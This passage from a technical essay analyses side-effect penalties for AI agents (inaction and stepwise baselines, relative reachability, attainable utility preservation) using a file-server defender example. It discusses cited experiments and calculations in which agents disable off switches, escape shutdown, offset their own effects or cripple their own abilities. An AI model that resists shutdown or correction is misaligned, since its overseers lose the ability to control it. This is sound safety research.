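| Attainable utility, decrease-only | Sometimes offsets | Not tested |
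| Attainable utility, absolute | Offsets | Not tested |

The two undiscounted measures that pass do so because the agent can put the vase back at any time. Taking it off the belt is reversible, so it carries no penalty and leaves nothing to offset. Absolute penalties always count the rescue as a change. Krakovna and colleagues were surprised by the mixed result for attainable utility and thought it probably came from the learning algorithm failing to converge.

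As in the sushi experiment, these results use the best weight for each measure. Reducing the weight doesn't help much here, because once the agent has collected the reward of 50, it has no task-related reason to keep the vase safe, so even a small penalty can determine its next action. With the starting-state baseline, every measure left the vase safe, because the vase was intact at the start.

Turner and colleagues found the same behavior in their own version, where the vase disappears when it reaches a wall and the agent earns a reward of 1 for rescuing it. They gave the agents perfect models of this small world and let them plan nine steps ahead. The agents using AUP with an inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability put the vase back, while the agent with no penalty did not, so in this test the penalties caused the side effect.

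### A defender that stops defending

A defender can offset its work in the same way. Suppose the operators pay it a reward of 30 the first time it stops the attacker from wiping the file, and nothing after that. With an absolute penalty and a weight of $\beta = 8$, the totals over ten steps are:

| Plan | Reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold for all ten steps | 30 | 40 | −10 |
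| Hold once, then do nothing | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Remove the attacker and keep the file | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Remove the attacker, then wipe the file | 30 | 22 | 8 |

The best plan is to hold once, collect the reward and let the attacker wipe the file in the next step. The world then matches the baseline, so the deviation falls from 0.5 to 0. A defender that has already removed the attacker can't fully return to the baseline, but it can reduce the deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 by wiping the file it has just saved. The resulting state, (W,R), differs from the baseline only because the attacker is gone.

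The decrease-only penalty creates neither incentive. It is 0 whether the defender keeps holding or stops, and 0.25 after removal whether or not the file is intact. But it also gives the defender no reason to keep holding, because after the first hold, holding and stopping have the same value.

Discounting breaks this tie in the attacker's favor. While the defender holds, it is one step further from each of the two states with a wiped file than it would be in the baseline. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, this gives holding a decrease-only penalty of

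$$\frac{(1-\gamma) + (\gamma - \gamma^2)}{4} = \frac{1-\gamma^2}{4},$$

or about 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the vase experiment. That is tiny, but the defender can avoid it by letting the attacker wipe the file. After removal, the penalty is still 0.25 with or without the file, so discounting adds no reason to wipe it.

On the many-file server described earlier, the absolute penalty can also encourage a defender to sacrifice some of the files. If the attacker would have wiped $m$ files by now and the defender has let $j$ of those go, the penalty is

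$$2^{-j} - 2^{-m}.$$

If the attacker would have wiped ten files, the defender's penalty is about 0.999 for saving all ten and about 0.499 for saving nine, because losing one file halves the number of states the defender can reach. With a weight of 8, giving up that file reduces the weighted penalty by about 4 units of reward at every step. The decrease-only penalty is 0 however many files the defender saves.

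*Low impact* includes much larger versions of the same problem. In one, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual death rate where it was. In another, people use an AI to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from other AI systems, and the AI then acts to raise the risk again.

### Paying only while the file is safe

Prohibiting all offsetting would also prevent useful repairs. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so people want the agent to undo its own action by closing the door. The inaction baseline encourages this because the vase is intact in the world where the agent stayed at home. Similarly, a defender that disconnects a server to remove an intruder should reconnect it afterward. Krakovna and colleagues judge offsetting by whether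 the effect being undone is part of the task. Opening the door was only a way to get to the store, whereas the agent took the other vase off the belt in order to keep it intact.

Their remedy is to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step while the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt. They argue that designers can't be expected to list everything an agent shouldn't do, but can reasonably be expected to specify what it should achieve.

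This works on the server if the reward is large enough. Suppose the defender gets $r$ at every step that ends with an intact file. Under the absolute penalty, it nets $r - \beta/2$ per step while it protects the file and 0 if it lets the attacker win. With $\beta = 8$, it will defend the file only if $r$ is more than 4. In that case, it also has no reason to wipe the file after removing the attacker.

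Under the decrease-only penalty, any positive $r$ makes the defender protect the file, but if $r$ is small, it holds rather than removes the attacker. If each hold again works 99% of the time, the file stays intact for an average of about 63 of the 100 steps, so holding earns about $63r$. Removal keeps the file intact for all 100 steps and earns $100r - 200$ after the penalty. The defender therefore prefers removal only if $r$ is more than about 5.4.

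The absolute penalty does better for some rewards. It penalizes holding and removal equally, so once $r$ exceeds 4, the defender prefers removal because it is more reliable. With a reward of 5, the defender would remove the attacker under the absolute penalty, but would hold under the decrease-only penalty and probably lose the file.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. On the server, a defender that earns 6 per step under the absolute penalty has 2 left after the penalty for rescuing the file. It would accept up to another 0.25 of deviation per step, from damage elsewhere, before it gave up the file. Lindner and colleagues also note that continuing to reward an agent after it has finished gives it a reason to avoid being shut down.

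Their other objection is that many tasks have no distinct finished state. Rewarding an agent for an intact file is easy when there is one file and the operators can check it. A reward for a secure network is harder to specify, because an intruder may be inside without having damaged anything yet.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline. They suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which others, to identify the consequences of completing the task. The agent could then undo its other effects but not those consequences. On the server, it could restore a network connection it had cut but could not undo the benefits of saving the file. They describe how this would work for tasks with a clear goal state, but extending it to continuing tasks, such as keeping attackers out, is still an open problem.

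## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The longer an agent works, the further the real world drifts from an imagined one in which it never acted. Under the inaction baseline, the agent pays for that whole distance at every step. The stepwise inaction baseline starts the imagined world afresh each time. The state for comparison is the one that would follow from the agent's present state if the agent took the no-op:

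$$s'_{t+1} = T_\varnothing(s_t).$$

The inaction baseline uses $T_\varnothing^{\,t+1}(s_0)$ instead. The two agree at the first step, when $s_t$ is still $s_0$, and can differ from then on.

Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline so that an agent would be penalized only once for each action. Suppose an agent takes a vase off a conveyor belt. At that step, the vase is safe in the actual state but still on the belt in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the difference. One step later, the actual state and the baseline both follow from a world in which the vase is safe, so there is no difference left to penalize. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent now receives the penalty for a change at the same time as the reward for it, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

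The stepwise baseline also requires less knowledge. A defender that has run for a year needs to know only what an intruder would do next, not what the intruder would have done over that year if the defender had never run. Naiff and Goel, who call this the future inaction baseline, note that it replaces counterfactual reasoning about the past with a prediction. The defender can calculate the penalty from its previous state, without a record of how it reached that state.

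The baseline did well in experiments. In Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, agents using it left the sushi for the diner and kept the rescued vase off the belt, whichever deviation measure they used. Turner and colleagues compared seven agents on five tests, and only AUP with this baseline and an absolute penalty passed all five. The baseline remains a standard choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses it with a decrease-only penalty.

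Turner and colleagues also identify the assumption behind this baseline: the world keeps changing to suit the designers' real goals as the agent acts. They wanted to leave room for people to respond to the agent. An attacker can respond too, and the baseline then includes its next move along with everyone else's.

### The server after the first step

The two inaction baselines agree at first, so the first-step penalties on the file server are the same as before. The penalties differ once the attacker is gone. The server is then in (I,R), where nothing happens by default, so the defender can keep the file without further penalty. If it wipes the file, it loses the option of an intact file on a clean server and receives a penalty of 0.25. Under the inaction baseline, wiping the file at this point reduced the absolute penalty.

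Take again the defender that earns 30 the first time it stops the attacker from wiping the file, with an absolute penalty and a weight of 8. Over ten steps, the totals are now:

| Plan | Reward | Total penalty | Net | Net under the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold for all ten steps | 30 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| Hold once, then do nothing | 30 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
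| Remove the attacker and keep the file | 30 | 4 | 26 | −10 |
| Remove the attacker, then wipe the file | 30 | 6 | 24 | 8 |

Destroying the rescued file is no longer worthwhile, and a lasting rescue is now worth its penalty. But the defender does just as well if it holds once and then lets the attacker through. A hold lasts only one step, so each renewal is a new action with a new penalty. A one-time penalty therefore helps only with effects that persist by themselves.

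### Damage becomes the new default

The stepwise baseline resets at every step, so once the attacker has wiped the file, every later comparison starts with the file already wiped. Doing nothing in (W,L) carries no penalty, while removing the attacker carries a penalty of 0.25. The starting-state baseline gave the same penalties when the operators took the snapshot after the wipe. The stepwise baseline in effect takes a new snapshot at every step, whether or not anyone has checked the server first.

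This matters most when the damage is reversible. Suppose an attacker has encrypted a file and the defender holds the key. The defender can restore the file in one step, and it could encrypt the file again in one step. Let the reachability discount be 0.9, so that a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9. If the defender restores the file, the actual state is "restored" and the baseline is "encrypted":

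| State in the sum | From baseline (encrypted) | From actual (restored) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Restored | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |

The decrease-only penalty counts only the first line and divides by two, the number of states, which gives 0.05. The absolute penalty counts both lines and gives 0.1. If the defender leaves the file encrypted, the actual state matches the baseline and both penalties are zero.

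With a weight of 8, restoring the file incurs a single penalty of 0.4 or 0.8, which even a small reward for the repair would offset. Without such a reward, the penalty discourages the repair. A starting-state baseline from before the attack encourages it, because leaving the file encrypted incurs a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 before weighting at every step until the file is restored. Over a hundred steps, the weighted penalty comes to 40 or 80. The inaction baseline is the least favorable to repair if the attack would have happened without the defender, because it penalizes the defender for as long as the restored file stays readable.

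A slow attack can destroy everything without the defender ever paying for its inaction. On the many-file server, suppose the attacker wipes one file per step and the defender does nothing. Each loss is the default when it happens, so the total penalty is 0 even after the last file has gone. Saving a file, by contrast, has a price under the absolute penalty. If $m$ files have already gone, blocking the attacker for one step costs

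$$2^{-m} - 2^{-(m+1)} = 2^{-(m+1)},$$

when the comparison looks only one step ahead. That is 1/2 for the first file and 1/1024 for the tenth. The penalty therefore discourages intervention most at the start of the attack, when there is most to save.

A similar baseline uses the present state instead of the state that would follow from doing nothing. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't observe everything, and defines inaction symbolically as an action that leaves the world unchanged. This causes no problem in the one-round game that Nayebi analyzes first, where only the agent and its human overseer act. On a server under attack, however, the world changes even when the agent does nothing. If the reachability figures serve as Nayebi's auxiliary scores, letting the attacker wipe the file incurs a penalty of 0.5 and holding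 incurs none. The defender would have a reason to resist damage while it was happening, but after the wipe the present state contains the wiped file, so the penalty gives no more reason to repair it than the stepwise baseline does.

### The falling vase

Looking only one step ahead misses slower effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high window and could still catch it at the next step. Reachability and attainable utility both assume that the agent will act optimally from then on, so it has lost no options yet and dropping the vase incurs little or no penalty. If the agent then does nothing, the vase breaks, but this incurs no penalty either, because the vase would also have broken under the default of doing nothing.

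An inaction rollout catches this. The agent's model runs the world forward from the actual state and from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either case, and the penalty compares the two forecasts. In one forecast the vase hits the ground, and in the other it stays in the agent's hand. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole forecast. For relative reachability, they replace the reachability of each state $x$ with

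$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{Reach}\bigl(s^{(k)}; x\bigr),$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops starting from $s$. Here $\gamma$ is the agent's ordinary discount on future rewards, which is separate from any discount inside $\mathrm{Reach}$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1.

If the penalty for smashing a vase outright is $D$, then the penalty for dropping one that breaks $n$ steps later is $\gamma^n D$, provided the agent could still catch it until it breaks. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fall of two steps, the agent receives 81% of the full penalty when it lets go.

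Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later time, the ninth step in their experiments. They report that the length of the forecast made no difference once it covered the relevant events. A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed their off-switch test, while the version with rollouts passed. Krakovna and colleagues object that a comparison at a single time misses every effect that comes later. Naiff and Goel also raise the difficulty of choosing a long enough window.

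### Holding the attacker off or removing it

Whether the penalty uses rollouts, and of which kind, decides how it ranks a temporary block against a permanent removal. Consider first the absolute penalty without rollouts. Holding costs 0.5 at every step, because the defender must renew the hold each time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total for holding forever is

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5.$$

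Removal is penalized 0.5 once. The penalty thus favors removal, the drastic and irreversible action, by a factor of ten, although a side-effect penalty is meant to discourage such actions. If the live actor turns out to be an administrator, a hold is a nuisance that ends when somebody notices, while removal locks the administrator out permanently.

Rollouts change the price of a hold. After a hold the server is in (I,L), and if the defender then does nothing, the attacker wipes the file one step later. The forecast from (I,L) is therefore (I,L) once and (W,L) from then on. The baseline (W,L) stays as it is. With undiscounted reachability, the rollout values are:

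| State $x$ | After holding, from (I,L) | Baseline, from (W,L) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (I,L) | $1-\gamma$ | 0 | $-(1-\gamma)$ |
| (W,L) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (I,R) | $1-\gamma$ | 0 | $-(1-\gamma)$ |
| (W,R) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two states with an intact file are reachable only at the start of the forecast, which has a weight of $1-\gamma$. The absolute penalty for one hold is the sum of the sizes of the differences, divided by four:

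$$\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{4} = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}.$$

If the defender holds forever, it pays this at every step, and the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma}{2} = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The penalty for removal is still 0.5, because neither (I,R) nor (W,L) changes when the defender does nothing, so averaging doesn't change the penalty. Holding forever now has the same total penalty as removing the attacker. This makes sense, since each hold postpones the wipe by one step and is penalized for that one step. If the defender only needs to hold for five steps, until staff arrive, the total penalty is $(1 - 0.9^5)/2$, or about 0.2, so a temporary block has a smaller penalty than removal.

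Turner and colleagues' single-time comparison gives a hold no penalty if the forecast runs for at least one step after it, because the attacker has wiped the file by the end of the forecast, as in the baseline.

| Absolute penalty, $\gamma = 0.9$ | One hold | Holding forever | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollout | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average over the rollout | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| End of the rollout only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

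All three versions go by the name of the stepwise inaction baseline, and they rank the two defenses in three different ways.

The method of comparison makes no difference here under the decrease-only penalty. The penalty is 0 for holding and 0.25 for removal, so if holds sometimes fail, it again favors holding even though holding is the weaker defense.

A penalty for irreversible effects can also stop an agent from rescuing someone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes agents that could free a trapped person only by smashing a vat. An agent given the task reward and a decrease-only stepwise penalty kept the vats intact and hardly ever rescued anyone. It learned to rescue people after the researchers added a separate reward for improving other people's situation.

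On the server, a reward for each step that ends with an intact file can serve that purpose, and it can be much smaller under the stepwise baseline. Under the inaction baseline with an absolute penalty and a weight of 8, the reward had to exceed 4 per step. With the stepwise baseline, removal incurs a penalty of 4 units only once, while a reward of $r$ per step is worth $10r$ in total when $\gamma = 0.9$, so any $r$ above 0.4 is enough. With averaged rollouts, the same threshold applies to holding.

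### Doors and red lights

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but they give it no incentive to prevent the effect afterward. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go to the store and lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. It is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. At the next step, doing nothing means leaving the door open. Closing the door can't lower the total penalty, and an absolute penalty would raise it, because closing the door is a further change.

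The problem is more serious in a driving example. An agent has to drive along a straight road, so it accelerates. The car then keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout from the moving car ends in a collision, while the rollout from the parked car does not, so the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light, so braking counts as a departure from the baseline.

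If the collision counts as a deviation of $D$ and there is no discounting, an agent that accelerates and runs the light receives a penalty of $D$. Under an absolute penalty, an agent that accelerates and then brakes receives about twice that: $D$ for accelerating and roughly $D$ again for braking, because the pedestrian's survival differs from the forecast. A decrease-only penalty removes most of the second $D$ but still gives the agent no reason to brake.

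The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake, to close the door, and to put a rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes all three incentives, so it eliminates the reason for harmful offsetting, such as returning the vase, but also for useful offsetting, such as braking or closing the door.

A defender might open a firewall port to download a security patch. If its model predicts that an intruder will come in through the port, the stepwise penalty for opening it includes the break-in. Once the port is open, doing nothing means leaving it open and letting the predicted break-in happen, so the penalty gives the defender no reason to close the port when the download finishes. If the penalty is absolute, meaning it counts changes in either direction, it discourages closing the port because that would prevent the break-in.

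Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan of several steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. This amounts to an inaction baseline that restarts with each plan. The agent would then have a reason to close the door within the same plan, but no reason to undo things it did long ago. Naiff and Goel expect that even unwanted offsetting might do little harm over a short period. On the server, offsetting could still do a great deal of harm, because the agent can let the attacker wipe a file in a single step.

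Another possible compromise restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward, assuming that such rewards are rare. The agent on its way to the store has not yet earned a reward, so the door stays closed in the baseline and the agent has a reason to close it. For the defender, the restart protects a rescued file only if the file would stay intact without further effort. If the defender earns its reward by removing the attacker, the new baseline has an intact file and no attacker, so wiping the file afterward would bring a penalty of 0.25. But if it earns the reward by holding, the new baseline starts with the attacker still active, and one step later the file in the baseline is gone again.

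### Paying to have fewer options

Reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent could do, so an agent can change its penalties by changing its own abilities. Armstrong shows this with a small grid world in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. A robot gets a reward of $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. Its single auxiliary goal is worth $p$ the first time it stands on a red button, which it does not intend to visit. Moving from $n$ squares away from the red button to $m$ squares away incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$.

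The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps. It brings the robot from seven squares away from the red button to within three, and then away again, at a total cost of $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A detour avoids the red button but takes 46 steps. Armstrong then lets the robot block itself, as a free action, from moving south for more than 30 turns. The robot can't reach the red button until the block ends, wherever it stands, so walking past the button no longer changes anything. For a block of 31 turns it pays once:

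$$p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about $0.45p$, compared with about $0.50p$ for the direct route without the block. The robot would therefore sacrifice up to $0.05p$ of reward to lose an ability it never planned to use. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would sacrifice reward to restrict its own later choices in this way. The result depends on the numbers. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the figures are about $0.52p$ for a block of that length and only $0.32p$ for the direct route, although a shorter block might still be worthwhile.

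Armstrong's argument applies to all three baselines, though the post's title refers to the inaction and starting-state baselines and its opening to the stepwise one. The worked example uses the stepwise baseline, since the robot is penalized for the change in distance at each move. Armstrong then extends the argument to the other two baselines. Under these, the imagined robot stays seven squares from the red button, and the real one incurs a penalty of $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$ whenever it is $n$ squares away. The real robot would gain by making sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. A commenter on the post agrees that the other baselines can have this effect, and adds that an agent's willingness to limit its own power is sometimes welcome.

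In all three cases, the deviation measure depends on the agent's best possible future actions. A measure built on facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, would give the robot no reason to block itself. But it would not make the stepwise baseline safe, since Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent could use a subagent to get around any impact measure with this baseline.

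Turner had earlier proved that an agent using the original form of AUP is consistent over time, which seems to contradict Armstrong. The theorem concerns a fixed plan of actions numbered 0 to $n$. Let $u$ be the task value of the plan and $P_k$ the scaled penalty for action $k$. When the agent has reached action $i$, it subtracts the penalties still to come and also those it has already incurred:

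$$u - \sum_{k=i}^{n} P_k - \sum_{k=0}^{i-1} P_k = u - \sum_{k=0}^{n} P_k.$$

The right-hand side is the plan's value at the start. If the penalty scale stays constant, the agent expects to value the plan the same way throughout, so it won't regret having started.

The two results are compatible because Turner's agent sticks to its plan while the available actions stay the same, whereas Armstrong's robot gives up reward to change which actions are available. Treating "unable to move south" as a feature of the state would restore formal consistency in Armstrong's example. The robot would then be an ordinary reward maximizer, but it would still disable itself. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves a different kind of consistency for a scheme that prices each action against a fixed safe default. Under that scheme, if one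 outcome is at least as risky as another at a later time, it is also at least as risky earlier.

A defender on the file server can face the same choice as the robot. Suppose the operators want to watch the attacker, so they reward the defender only while the file is intact and the attacker is still live. The defender then has to hold at every step. Under the absolute penalty without rollouts, each hold is penalized by 0.5, and half of that is for keeping open the option of a clean server with an intact file. If the defender destroys its own tool for removing attackers, that option disappears and the penalty for each hold falls to 0.25. Destroying the tool adds a single penalty of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for holding forever is 5 with the tool and 3 without it, so the defender does better by permanently giving up its ability to remove an attacker.

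Averaged rollouts remove the incentive to destroy the tool. A defender that destroys it then receives a penalty of 0.275 for the destruction and 0.25 in total for the holds, or 0.525 altogether, while a defender that keeps the tool receives 0.5. The decrease-only penalty never creates the incentive, because it doesn't penalize holding.

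## Shutdown by an operator and disablement by an attacker

So far the defender has stayed on, and only the file has been at risk. But an intruder who knows about the defender may disable it first. The defender's operators may also need to switch it off, perhaps because it has locked out the wrong person. The defender might be able to prevent either action.

Researchers have mostly studied shutdown by an operator. They call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi restates five criteria for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent shuts down if somebody presses the shutdown button, doesn't stop humans from pressing it, doesn't try to get it pressed, builds only sub-agents that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. None of these criteria depends on who presses the button.

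### The penalty for escaping

An agent that earns reward only while it is on has a reason to avoid shutdown, but AUP can give it a reason to accept it. Once the agent is off, it can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so its attainable utility for each is 0. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, escaping raises all these values. An absolute penalty includes these gains, so the escape counts as a very large change.

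Turner introduced AUP in a 2018 post under the username TurnTrout, with a small worked example. An agent stands in the leftmost of three squares, and a human nearby may switch it off. The agent can disable the switch. It has three auxiliary goals, which are to be in the left, middle and right squares, each worth 1 if the agent can achieve it and 0 if not. Suppose the agent believes that the human is 95% likely to switch it off. Then

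$$\text{Penalty}(\text{disable}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0.95\cdot\bigl(|0-1| + |0-1| + |0-1|\bigr) = \tfrac{19}{20}.$$

In the remaining 5% of cases the agent would have stayed on anyway, so disabling the switch makes no difference to its abilities.

This early version of AUP scales the penalty differently from the later paper. The designers choose a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and use its penalty as the impact unit. They also set a budget $N$, which is the number of such units that the agent may spend. With an impact unit of 0.5 and a budget of 1, the scaled penalty is

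$$\frac{\text{Penalty}}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}} = \frac{0.95}{1\cdot 0.5} = 1.9.$$

The task is never worth more than 1, so any plan with a scaled penalty above 1 has a negative value. Doing nothing has no penalty and is never worth less than 0. The agent therefore never disables the switch, even if its task is to reach the right-hand square and it can't get there before the human acts.

The penalty also discourages the agent from switching itself off. If it did, it would lose its abilities in the 5% of cases where it would otherwise have stayed on, for a scaled penalty of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$.

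In another variant, the agent learns late that shutdown is coming. It initially believes the chance is only 0.1%, and the human has to spend a turn taking out the off-switch before pressing it. At first, disabling the switch would have a scaled penalty of 0.002 and gain the agent at most 0.001, so it does nothing. Then it sees the human take out the switch. Shutdown is now almost certain, and the agent still has time to prevent it. But the agent's new beliefs also change the default to a world in which it is off, so the scaled penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 1.9, and the agent again does nothing.

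Turner generalized the example in a result labeled Theorem 3. Suppose that avoiding being disabled is the best action for the agent's task, and that the agent expects to gain additional utility $U$ if it isn't disabled. Then it accepts being switched off whenever

$$U < \frac{\text{Penalty}(\text{avoid})}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

Since utility is at most 1, every agent accepts shutdown if the right-hand side is greater than 1. Turner expected this to be true almost always if designers chose a cautious budget and impact unit. Turner also said that the theorem covers anything in the environment that may disable the agent, not only off-switches. The post presents this as an advantage because it counteracts an agent's drive to protect itself.

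### An intruder at the switch

The same remark implies a problem for a defender. Suppose an intruder is 95% likely to kill the defender's process, and the defender can prevent it. The three auxiliary goals are again worth 0 to a disabled agent and 1 to a running one. The penalty for preventing the attack is 19/20 and the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the defender lets the intruder disable it. The formula includes the probability that somebody will disable the agent, but not who would do it or why.

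The late-warning variant also applies to attackers. A defender that doesn't expect an attack receives only a tiny penalty for protecting itself beforehand. Once it sees the intruder trying to disable its process, the penalty for protecting itself is close to the maximum.

The defender can incur the penalty for nonviolent actions too. Suppose it could alert the staff, which would cut its chance of being disabled from 95% to 10%. Its expected ability to pursue each goal would rise from 0.05 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.85 and a scaled penalty of 1.7, so the defender would not raise the alarm.

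No budget makes the defender resist intruders and obey operators, because a budget large enough to make it resist intruders also makes it resist operators. Suppose the task is worth 1 to a defender that stays on and 0 to one that doesn't, and the chance of being disabled is $p$. Preventing disablement then gains $p$ and incurs a scaled penalty of $2p/N$, where $N$ is the budget. The defender gives in if $N$ is below 2 and resists if it is above 2, whatever the value of $p$.

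A commenter on Turner's post asked about a milder case, in which humans are about to put a powerful agent in a box where it can do much less. Turner replied that seizing control would have a larger penalty than going into the box, because going into the box is the default outcome. An intruder who cuts a defending agent's network connections also confines it in this way.

If the defender is certain that it will be disabled whatever it does, the original form of AUP stops it from acting at all. The impact unit falls to 0, because no action can change abilities that the agent is about to lose. Turner's rule for that case gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01. This is a sensible failsafe when an agent's owners are about to shut it down, but it would also stop a defender under attack from saving a copy of the file before the attacker disables it.

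### Off-switch experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested how the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains affect an agent's behavior in a grid world with an off switch. The episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables the switch. The desired behavior is to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
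| Unreachability | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, decrease-only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Attainable utility, absolute | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

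Discounting made no difference to the reachability measures. As in the other experiments, these results are for the best of eight weights, so the failures are more informative than the successes. An agent could pass this test with a weight so high that it never does anything, because it isn't supposed to reach its goal. But with the inaction baseline, the decrease-only penalties failed at all eight weights.

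The experiment didn't include the stepwise baseline, because this world involves chance and the method for computing rollouts assumed a world without it. Turner and colleagues did include that baseline when they introduced this world. Their agents left the switch alone with an absolute penalty and either inaction baseline, as long as the penalty used rollouts. Agents disabled the switch under the decrease-only version of AUP and under relative reachability, which in their test was also decrease-only and used the inaction baseline. An agent with a decrease-only penalty might, for example, hide in a factory from the people who want to correct it, since the penalty doesn't count what the agent gains by staying on.

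Turner and colleagues also use a calculation to show why rollouts matter here. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it at once is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting one step is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is 1. If the comparison were with an agent that is shut down, the difference would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore escape shutdown with a tiny fraction of the proper penalty if it disables the switch early.

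Krakovna and colleagues caution that the contrast between decrease-only and absolute penalties depends on how interruption is implemented. The contrast held in their off-switch world, where interruption ends the episode, but not in another grid world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems* describes that second world as a warehouse where a pink tile in a narrow corridor interrupts the agent half the time, leaving it stuck until the episode ends. The agent can disable the tile by taking a longer route over a purple button.

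The two worlds also differ in what happens by default. In the warehouse, an agent that does nothing never steps on the tile and is never interrupted, so in the inaction baseline it can still move. This may partly explain the different results. Attacks can differ in the same way. Disablement is the default when an intruder seeks out the defender, but not when a trap works only if the defender investigates it.

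### Yielding to both or resisting both

The file server example shows the consequences of each setting. Suppose that if the defender does nothing, a live actor disables it and wipes the file in the same step. The defender can block the actor for one step or remove it permanently, and either action prevents both effects. As before, each of the four states has one auxiliary goal, and all four goals are worth 0 to a disabled defender.

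| First action | Inaction baseline, absolute | Inaction baseline, decrease-only | Starting-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and be switched off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the actor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The stepwise baseline gives the same figures as the inaction baseline at this first step. With the starting-state baseline, absolute and decrease-only penalties are equal.

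The absolute penalty for holding is twice what it was when only the file was in danger. The defender can still reach all four states, while in the baseline it can reach none. The penalty for removing the actor is smaller because the defender can then reach only two states. So the defender is penalized less for surviving if it gives up some of its abilities in the process.

The decrease-only penalty is 0 in every row. It neither encourages nor discourages resistance, so whether the defender resists depends on the task reward. A defender rewarded for each step the file stays intact will resist. The penalty is also 0 for damage unrelated to self-defense, because a running defender has lost nothing compared with being switched off, however much it damages the server. This exemption lasts for the rest of the run with the inaction baseline, but only until the threat of being switched off has passed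 with the stepwise baseline.

These zeros leave the defender free to do its job against an intruder, but also free to disobey an administrator who switches it off because it is faulty and deletes an old file. The absolute penalty makes the defender give way to the administrator, as it should, but also to the intruder.

Krakovna raised this problem in a comment on Turner's 2018 post. The off switch in the grid world could represent a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should disable. Penalizing gains in ability leads to the wrong behavior if the switch is an obstacle. Krakovna concluded that the agent needs more information about where the obstacle comes from, which this grid world doesn't provide. Another commenter suggested keeping the same symbols but imagining that they represent a bucket of water about to fall on the agent and a button that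 stops it.

The caveat about interruption also matters on the server. An intruder might revoke the defender's permissions instead of killing its process. The defender would then be stuck in the state with a wiped file and a live intruder, the only state that would still count as reachable. The absolute penalty would be 0.75 for both holding and removal, while the decrease-only penalty would still be 0 for holding but 0.25 for removal. These penalties differ from those when the process is killed, even though both methods stop the defender equally well.

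### Comparing with an agent that is still on

The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern because its baseline includes a running defender. Switching the defender off therefore counts as a loss of everything, and holding the actor off incurs no penalty. A baseline that uses the present state gives the same figures at the first step.

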